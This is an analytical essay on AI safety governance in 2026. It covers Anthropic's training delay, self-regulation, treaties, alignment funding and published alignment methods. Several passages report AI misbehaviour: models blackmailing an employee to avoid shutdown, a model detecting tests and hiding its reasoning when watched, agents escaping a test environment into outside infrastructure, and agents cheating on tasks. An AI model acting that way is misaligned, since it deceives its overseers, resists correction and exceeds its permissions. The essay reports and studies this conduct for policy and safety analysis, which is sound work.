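A lead helps safety only if whoever holds it is willing to slow down. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would do so on a small scale. It had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

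Anthropic is using the time to improve alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Mathur reports that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This weakens the argument from a national lead, since Anthropic cannot use a 12-month lead over China to slow down if OpenAI would overtake it in three months. American companies would have to agree to slow down together, and Benton warns that such an agreement could currently expose them to antitrust liability.

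According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The effect is small because Anthropic has postponed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have. When the run starts in January, it should use better methods than it would have in November, so the company makes up most of the lost time.

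Lifland thinks another of Anthropic's commitments would matter more if kept. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later ones more capable. If it did this throughout the period in which AI speeds up AI research, the forecasting model projects that AI's ability to fully automate that research would be delayed by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These effects build up because the wait applies to every new frontier model, whereas the training delay happens once. The figures are uncertain because they are medians of wide distributions from a model of something that has never happened.

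The estimate of two to three days also covers only dates and doesn't count anything Anthropic does to make the next model safer. If the restricted clusters are ready before training starts, the weights will be harder to steal, whether the model arrives two days late or 40. Better training data would also help regardless of the delay. The estimate also leaves out any influence on other companies, which might copy the delay or take advantage of it.

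So the delay could make one model much safer while adding almost no time for alignment research in general. People who think careful engineering will make AI safe have reason to value it, but two or three more days matter very little to those who think researchers still have to make a fundamental discovery.

Outsiders cannot easily check either benefit. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in an October securities filing. The post takes this as a sign that the delay is real, since a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, but criticizes Anthropic for later presenting the same delay as safety leadership. Anthropic's products came out as usual in the meantime.

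The same post describes what may be a larger sacrifice. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back Mythos, the model with exceptional hacking abilities, from February to June 2026, probably giving up much of a several-month lead. This is better evidence that a company will sometimes put safety ahead of its competitive position, although here too the estimate of the lost lead is Anthropic's own.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day the training delay was announced, WPXI reports, but the rise does not clearly show that the market rewards caution. The index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that same day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.

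### Companies as judges of their own safety

Critics of the company-led approach object more to companies deciding what the research results mean than to companies doing the research. David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, thinks Amodei is right about the race to the bottom. But in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

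Both sides can cite OpenAI's behaviour in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* recounts that the company found its new model, Astra, to be extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. The pause was expensive. The testers then found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. They told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

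A company under less pressure might have kept looking for an answer. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. One careless company could therefore lower the standard at a more careful one, the opposite of the effect Amodei hopes for.

Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators, who are supposed to have roughly the same access as employees, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Mowshowitz reports that neither company has fully kept its promise, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

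Most research could stay with the developers while somebody else makes the final judgement. The developers' access to new models is a reason to leave the research with them, but it is no objection to outside judgement, because a scientist who is well placed to improve a model is not necessarily well placed to decide whether their employer should sell it.

### Whether safety researchers should leave

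On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at the leading companies (Bengio, 2026). He accepts that they have "vastly more information and resources" inside the companies than the public does. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts are not doing enough to slow the race, and sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship.

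He also rejects the argument based on a national lead, and each American company's claim that it must be first because only it would use the technology morally. He thinks that neither the United States, China, nor any company is ready to build such systems safely. If he is right, it matters less which of them is ahead.

Some people inside the companies share part of his diagnosis. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as writing in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The best models and a large staff have not been enough so far, though researchers elsewhere might not do better either.

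Bengio suggests that researchers instead join organisations like his LawZero, which has no shareholders and is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to it that month. LawZero would solve the access problem if it could build models about as capable as the companies' models. Otherwise it will have to show that methods developed on weaker models also work on stronger ones.

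The writer Scott Alexander has argued against urging safety-minded staff to resign. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports trying for a global pause but expects the attempt to fail. Survival would then depend on how careful the companies were, and they would probably be less careful without their most worried employees. Mowshowitz replies that resignations with a public warning clearly work, and that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

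Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September supports Mowshowitz's point about publicity. The announcement received more than 115 million views, according to Antonin, and lawmakers responded by calling for regulation. But at a Stanford event in November, Coxon said he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports.

Coxon had worked on pretraining, so Anthropic lost someone who was making its models more capable. Bengio's letter is likely to appeal most to people who check those models and try to make them safer. Losing them would harm safety inside the company more than losing Coxon, so their public warnings would have to do more good to make up for it. A warning from the hundredth person to leave would presumably attract less attention than Coxon's.

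OpenAI has meanwhile accepted that some alignment research belongs outside companies like itself. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project in February 2026. It stated that making artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) safe and beneficial to everyone "cannot be achieved by any single organization". OpenAI said it would keep investing heavily in its own alignment research and wanted the grant to support independent work, including conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside frontier companies.

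The statement contradicts the strongest form of the company-led view, that outsiders have little to add. It fits more easily with a division of labour in which universities and nonprofits work on theory and new ideas while developers keep the research that depends on their latest models. OpenAI can fund the first kind of work without committing to open the second to outsiders.

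## The case that shared research cannot replace binding rules and clear responsibility

OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project pays outsiders to look for better methods, but it does not oblige OpenAI to use what they find. Critics who favour binding rules think the real problem is that the few companies building the most capable systems have too few obligations like this. Calling alignment research a global public good suggests instead that the world lacks knowledge and should pool its money to get more.

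Hardly anyone defends this view as a whole. Diplomats, academics, politicians and AI researchers have each argued for parts of it, and many of them also want more alignment research.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

When the Alignment Project began, City AM reported that some researchers doubted whether voluntary coalitions could keep pace with AI while private companies controlled access to the most powerful systems. The article also questioned the project's independence because of its heavy reliance on corporate partners, including Anthropic, which builds some of the models that need aligning.

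A more recent agreement illustrates the first worry. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that under the accord, companies that train frontier models should monitor their capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the monitoring, and bring in an external auditor. An independent board committee should oversee all of this. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

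The accord gives nobody the power to stop one of the six companies from dismissing its auditor. A law alone would not fix this. At a panel in New Delhi in February 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect without an agency able to enforce them (Digital Watch, *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Amodei replies that laws are slow. His September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, argued that companies should set standards together while legislators work, with external evaluators inside each company to check that it keeps its commitments. Events have supported both sides. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) noted that 11 weeks after the essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Only voluntary steps were available,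 and they had not bound anyone.

Some binding rules exist. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the European Commission's AI Office and to the public. Since OpenAI chose to tell the public too, its report to the AI Office doesn't prove that the law prompted it to report. But European law at least gives a company a regulator to notify, whereas OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach through a public mailbox.

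California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of their test results, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. But a company can treat such a requirement as a formality. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the California law and kept a separate safety policy, which he regards as the real one.

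Whether corporate support threatens the research's independence depends on what it pays for. A company that donates computing power gains little influence over a proof in complexity theory. It could do more damage to a study of its own models, for example by discouraging questions with embarrassing answers. The project has an international advisory board to help set its direction, with members including Bengio and the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser. None of this gives the fund power over developers, but that is a fault only if governments treat the fund as a substitute for regulation.

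### A duty that everyone shares

Blomquist and colleagues raise a different concern about the phrase "global public good". People usually describe AI safety as the responsibility of the leading developers and the states that host them, which gives those parties a clear moral reason to act. If safety becomes everyone's responsibility, theirs may seem smaller. A company whose model caused an accident could blame the world for spending too little on research.

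Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) use language that a company might quote in this way. Their second Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, has a companion report on AI agents. The report describes responsibility for managing agents' risks as spread across developers, the businesses that deploy them, cloud providers and open-source projects, and concludes that no single actor can ensure an agent is reliable. This fairly describes an agent that a hospital has assembled from one company's model and another company's cloud service, but not the agent that broke into the Medicare website, because OpenAI both built the model and ran the test.

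Blomquist and colleagues add that the phrase could discourage companies from doing safety research. A company may make fewer advances if it expects to pay for them and then give them away.

The best reply is that paying for research and answering for harm are separate duties. Governments fund research on road safety, and a manufacturer that sells cars with faulty brakes is still liable. Blomquist and colleagues suggest matching the remedy to the problem. If one company can adopt a safeguard by itself, negotiating an international agreement wastes time. If a safeguard works only when several countries adopt it, concentrating on individual companies is a mistake. By this test, stopping an agent from bypassing access restrictions is OpenAI's job, while checking another country's claims about its training runs is a job for governments.

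Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as writing that AI companies should be legally liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed a new safety law. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. One reason is that a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

### Safeguards that developers leave unused

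The Singapore Consensus was written to promote safety research, but its executive summary warns against relying on research alone. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They conclude that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers adopt good practice. Contributors to the document include people at several frontier developers.

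The clearest example Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues give is child safety. Developers can filter abusive images out of training data, detect such images when a model produces them, and mark synthetic images so that others can identify them. The science is comparatively mature, and the researchers say the main obstacles are a lack of standardisation, limited adoption, and safeguards that users can easily remove.

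A developer might leave a known safeguard unused because it would bear only part of the harm from an accident. Suppose the safeguard costs $1 million and cuts the chance of an accident that would do $200 million of harm from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. On average it prevents $4 million of harm, so it is well worth the cost. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, the safeguard saves it just $400,000 on average, and it does better financially without it.

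A developer gains from a safeguard only when *s* × *d* × *H* is greater than *c*, where *c* is the safeguard's cost, *d* is how much it lowers the chance of an accident, *H* is the harm an accident would cause, and *s* is the share of that harm the developer bears. A rule can raise *s* by making the developer pay for more of the harm. In the example, the developer would adopt the safeguard once it had to bear more than a quarter of the harm. Incentives are therefore the constraint at current costs, but research can change that by lowering *c* or raising *d*. Even without a rule, the developer would adopt a version that cost less than $400,000.

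The finding on preventable incidents also has limits. It is easier to identify the safeguard that would have stopped an accident after the fact than to choose it beforehand from a long list. Past incidents also involved older models. To address the loss of control over more capable systems, the same experts ask for methods that do not yet exist in reliable form, such as tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. They also say that companies increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, and that human staff may struggle to check the result.

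Even child safety requires more research as well as adoption of existing methods. The experts still want more reliable ways to remove open-weight models' ability to make fake nude images, so that retraining a copy does not restore it. A law could require developers to filter their training data today, but complying with a law that required permanent removal would take methods researchers are still developing.

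### Costs without a say

Safety requirements may also be unfair to poorer countries. Blomquist and colleagues summarise a critique of climate policy by scholars of colonialism, who argue that an apparently neutral international framework can serve powerful countries by giving everyone the same duties for a problem that a few created. Blomquist and colleagues cite a sociological study which found that the nations of the global North had emitted more than three times their share of what the atmosphere could safely absorb, while the poorest tenth of the world's people had contributed less than 1 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions.

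The imbalance in AI is probably greater, since companies in a handful of countries train nearly all frontier models. Governments of developing countries may worry that safety requirements will slow their access to a technology they need for growth. At the New Delhi panel, Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said that small states cannot dictate the rules for AI systems from elsewhere. Singapore is rich, and poorer states have even less influence.

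Climate negotiators faced a similar complaint from countries that feared emissions limits would stop them from industrialising. The 1992 United Nations climate convention addressed it with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share the duty to protect the climate, but those that did more to cause the problem and can better afford to fix it have to do more. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, for instance, set binding emissions limits only for industrialised countries.

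Applied to AI, the principle might require every country to report serious incidents and maintain some basic ability to monitor the systems in use there. Countries that host frontier developers would also have to regulate them, pay for most of the research and help other countries build their own agencies. The climate convention treats China as a developing country, but for AI, China would be among the countries with the greatest obligations, along with the United States.

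Some economists and technologists would reply that safe AI could enrich every country so much that how the costs are shared hardly matters. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that a poor country's government could defend accepting real restrictions now in return for promised abundance later. The government would also have no guarantee of a seat among those who make the rules.

A better reply is that the rules can exempt almost everyone. If they apply only to the largest training runs, a start-up in Nairobi that adapts an existing model will never be subject to them, though it might have to wait longer or pay more for a new model. Some enforcement plans would burden poor countries more than the safety rules themselves. Under one proposal for an international certification body, certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, so a country without a working regulator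 could lose access to that trade.

Poorer countries also need the skill to apply published research. Sangbu Kim, the World Bank's vice-president for digital and AI, told the New Delhi panel that these countries need training and partnerships early on, including exercises in which large technology companies help them practise defending against AI-driven attacks.

### A treaty that can pause development

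Critics of voluntary cooperation have proposed several kinds of binding rule. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals for international agreements and outlines a "conditional AI safety treaty". The treaty would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

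The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. The European Union's AI Act uses the higher figure to identify models that pose a systemic risk. Scholefield and colleagues would leave the threshold to a network of national AI safety institutes, which would revise it as better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computation.

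The institutes or other public bodies would examine the internal workings of any model above the threshold, at intervals during its development and at the end. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. The treaty is conditional in that the country responsible would have to make sure a model's development paused only if the institutes judged that the model posed an unacceptable risk. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used, and inspectors could visit data centres.

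Some earlier plans would reserve the most powerful models for an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would not exempt such a laboratory, so even a joint project between governments would have to pass the treaty's audits. They think the treaty could work only if both the United States and China joined.

### Amodei's outline for a law

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the American legislation Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026. It would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to assess a new model's alignment, monitoring and security when they began training it, when they began using it internally and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block its training, internal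 use or release. Every frontier company would also have to host outside evaluators like those Anthropic already has, under an arrangement similar to bank supervision.

The outline would also require a company that had built a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Anthropic's own experimental wait is 14 days, so the law would require it to wait several times as long as it does now.

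Finally, the agency would set capability thresholds and stop companies from crossing them unless their safety measures had improved to match. Amodei gives no values for these thresholds. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicines, because a single company that did not comply could endanger the public.

VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially when they have a single family of models to test, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. A compliance programme that costs $20 million a year, for instance, would take a thousandth of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion,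 but all the revenue of one that earns $20 million.

Since Amodei would exempt smaller companies, the objection doesn't apply to most of the businesses Sacks mentions. It is stronger for a company trying to reach the frontier, which would take on the full cost just as it began to compete with Anthropic. A drawback of the exemption is that safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen point out, have long worried about smaller models, particularly those that people can download and alter.

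Others think Amodei asks for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and pointed to the bill he has drafted with Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz supports required risk reports and outside testing but doubts they would be effective, because he sees no way to write the requirement that would stop an unwilling company from gaming it.

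Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a law to become more likely when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

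OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which bears directly on Hogarth's claim, argues that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If so, the world would still need a limit even if alignment research succeeded completely. The paper also says that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. With shared standards, a cautious company would no longer fall behind for being cautious.

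They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the main yardstick, alongside other evaluations. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* words or word fragments that come next in a text, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The measure is precise, but how well a model predicts text may not reveal how dangerous its behaviour is.

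OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set out the idea eight days earlier. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he did not specify which safety milestone would let developers pass the first limit, how to measure it, or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman said the criteria should focus on how well people can monitor a model, but they did not say who would enforce them. For now, their proposal is another voluntary coalition, open to the same criticisms as the others.

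### What a rule can require

The strongest reply to all these critics is that a rule can require only what somebody knows how to do. Congress could order outside tests for loss of control next year, but it could not supply a test that works. Scholefield and colleagues concede that evaluation is an immature science and nobody has settled how to audit a frontier model. Small changes in a test's wording can alter the result, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might cause harm. AISI has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

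Pachocki's limits also depend on research. His example of a suitable milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Until researchers build one, developers that kept to his first limit would have to stay at that limit. Liability depends on research too, because a court can hardly find a developer negligent for not using a method that nobody had discovered.

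The regulator also needs enough people and tools. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require the US government's testing centre to evaluate every frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as the centre's capacity allowed.

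Even without any advance in research, a rule can settle what happens when nobody knows whether a model is safe. OpenAI released Astra after outside testers told the company that they could not determine whether the model was safe. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would require the developer to present positive evidence of safety. Under such a rule, the testers' finding would have kept Astra off the market.

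Such a rule would make research more urgent, because the model would stay unreleased until someone could produce the required evidence of safety. It would also shift the cost of that research to developers, because the evidence would be worth as much to a developer as the profits from the model it could not otherwise sell. But developers would pay for whatever satisfied the regulator, so if the regulator's test were poor, much of the money would go into passing it.

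## Whether alignment research is underfunded and whether its results spread

The need for rules that push developers to fund more alignment research depends on how much is already being done. If alignment knowledge is a public good, we would expect too little of it to be produced and published methods to spread easily. The evidence on how results spread is better than the evidence on the size of the funding shortfall.

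### The Alignment Project's first round

The Alignment Project launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government offered researchers grants of up to £1 million each and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Private funders would also invest in companies working on alignment. Geoffrey Irving called alignment "urgent and under-resourced" at the time, but did not say how large the shortfall was.

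By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the money added since the fund's launch. Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic and private funders joined at the same time. Earlier backers included Anthropic, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR).

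The backers include public bodies from only three countries, Britain, Canada and Australia, but the 60 projects are spread across eight. At least five countries therefore host projects that their governments did not help to fund, which is consistent with the free-riding argument. American companies and philanthropies did contribute, though their government did not.

The fund's money is also not fully pooled. Four Canadian researchers received support for their projects as part of the Alignment Project. Two of them work at Amii, a Canadian AI institute, and their grants came through CIFAR's own research programme (Amii, 2026). A government may find it easier to join an international fund if its contribution can support researchers at home.

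The AI Security Institute picked three projects to illustrate the range. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a checker that doesn't pursue its own goals should have less reason to deceive anyone. The system also tracks where its information came from and how far to trust it.

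Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people with different interests and information, to AI systems. Among other things, they ask what an AI system should remember. A developer can deliberately make a system forget something, which economists can't do when they design rules for people.

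At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but researchers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. Their method follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions. They will also test whether a related change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. A company might well have paid for that part, but the economists' work has a less obvious customer.

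The UK government and its AI Security Institute (AISI) both said in February that a second round of *The Alignment Project* would open in the summer of 2026, but it apparently did not. AISI now says on the project's website that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason. According to the same page, the first round awarded over £27 million. That was all the money the fund had announced, so a second round would presumably have needed more.

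### How much is too little

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60, or about one in 13 of the original applicants. This low success rate does not show how much good research went unfunded, since some applications were presumably weak or had little to do with alignment.

The 41 shortlisted proposals that received nothing are more informative. They had passed a review of their relevance, feasibility and originality, and AISI's staff had helped the applicants improve them. The average award was about £450,000, so funding all 41 would have cost roughly another £18 million. That is roughly the shortfall in this round if the reviewers turned the proposals down for lack of money, but the shortfall was smaller if they did so because the full proposals were disappointing.

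Even £18 million is not much by the standards of the larger backers. In October, Canada and Germany committed over $200 million to LawZero, more than five times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Either government could have paid for the remaining proposals if it had thought them worthwhile.

A worldwide total is much harder to estimate because it depends on what counts as alignment research. The Alignment Project's £27 million is for alignment alone, but the £360 million that Britain has put behind AISI also pays for testing models' hacking abilities. In November, Anthropic was reassigning more than 100 employees to security, monitoring and safeguards as well as alignment. If each of them cost the company $500,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, together they would cost more than $50 million a year, while the Alignment Project has raised about $36 million in total. A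 worldwide total could therefore miss most of the money if it left out developers' own staff, but it would include a lot of other work if it counted everything companies call safety.

Counting papers avoids the problem of secret budgets, but it covers only what researchers choose to publish, so a company that stops publishing looks the same as one that stops doing the research. It also gives a minor theoretical result the same weight as a method that changes how a company trains all its models.

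Even if somebody overcame these problems and found that alignment received 2 per cent of all spending on AI research, far below the third that the Venice scientists wanted, this would not prove that alignment was underfunded. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, while a mathematician working on alignment theory may need almost none, so alignment's share of researchers could be much larger than its share of the money.

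Whether alignment research is underfunded depends on what the next pound would achieve. A 2 per cent share would be enough if the only projects left were hopeless, but even 30 per cent would be too little if another £1 million would pay for a test that prevented £10 million of harm. Nobody knows the real benefit, and the figure in the earlier example with ten countries was invented.

Using more money would also require more people with the right skills. AISI offers its grantees an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with throughout the project. Such researchers are scarce, so it would be easier to double the budget than the number of advisers.

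Alignment research is plausibly underfunded, mainly because so much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. The missing second round is some further evidence, since the programme lapsed for at least a year even though the fund had attracted far more applicants than it could support and its backers had publicly promised to continue.

### A training method that Anthropic gave away

Companies pay for some alignment research and publish it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced serious misbehaviour by its Claude models in a set of fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reading a company's emails learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some earlier models blackmailed the employee.

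Anthropic's researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated examples of an AI system resisting temptation in similar situations. In three tests that gave the model chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 per cent to 15 per cent.

They then gave the model that wrote the answers extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training. The AI in the examples still resisted temptation, but now explained its ethical reasons more fully. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and training on a larger set reduced it to about 1 per cent.

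The most efficient material consisted of conversations in which a user with an ethical problem asked for advice, rather than dilemmas faced by an AI system. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asked whether automated defences should be able to cut off more of the network without human approval. About 3 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) of these conversations worked as well as some 85 million tokens of dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

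Most of the improvement depended on one step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time instead of about 1 per cent.

In other experiments, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behaved well reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 per cent to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of the documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, which could have undone them.

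Another developer could copy much of this. Kutasov and colleagues published the steps for making the advice conversations, the extra instructions they tried, and several of the prompts they used to generate documents and stories. The training text would be cheap to produce. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 3 million tokens would cost $45, or $900 if drafts and rewrites multiplied that by 20. The expensive part was testing many versions to find out which material worked, and other developers don't have to repeat it.

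Competitors may find a less welcome result just as useful. Training on situations close to the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits. A developer that trained this way would make its model look safer and its test less informative. Anthropic had trained two of its production models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on this kind of material.

Competitors got these methods later than Anthropic, which had already applied them to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 when it described them. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that other companies may get different results, because their models differ and the description may leave out important details. The researchers do not fully understand why some of the methods work, which makes it harder to know which details matter.

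Anthropic has published other methods too. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. When researchers told the model during training that cheating was allowed, the wider misbehaviour fell dramatically. Strict warnings against cheating made it worse. Few developers would have guessed that permitting cheating would help, but any developer that read about the method could try it by changing a few sentences of its training instructions.

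### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

Some companies' models behave noticeably better than others', which one might not expect if useful methods are public and easy to copy. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker of its own safety tests in December 2026, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on this test. Each agent attempts ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Gray Swan records the share of runs in which the agent cheated and averages it across the scenarios. It keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the test, as Anthropic once did with its dilemmas, but it also prevents outsiders from checking everything Gray Swan counts as cheating.

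OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both at 4.1 per cent. Open-weight models from Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

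The order near the top may not mean much. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 per cent, so a single scenario could explain the whole difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. The difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is too large to come from one scenario.

Even the best score leaves some cause for concern. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice that developers should aim for a rate "very close to 0%", because agents get many chances to cheat each day. If an agent had 100 chances in a day and a 0.8 per cent probability of cheating on each, it would cheat at least once on about 55 per cent of days. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the harm could grow even if the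 rate stays the same, since more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". He also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. It has also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests.

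### Secret methods, unequal effort or a different test

OpenAI and Anthropic hold the first seven places, possibly because they know something about preventing cheating that their competitors do not. If so, some of the most useful alignment knowledge is still a club good.

But models from the same company also differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of Gray Swan's runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Secrecy between companies presumably does not explain that gap. Google could have learned how to reduce cheating between the two releases, or it could have known already and taken more care with the newer model. Google's models also came first in a different test on the same tracker, which measures whether instructions hidden in a web page or document can take over an agent, so a company can evidently be very good at one kind of safety and poor at another.

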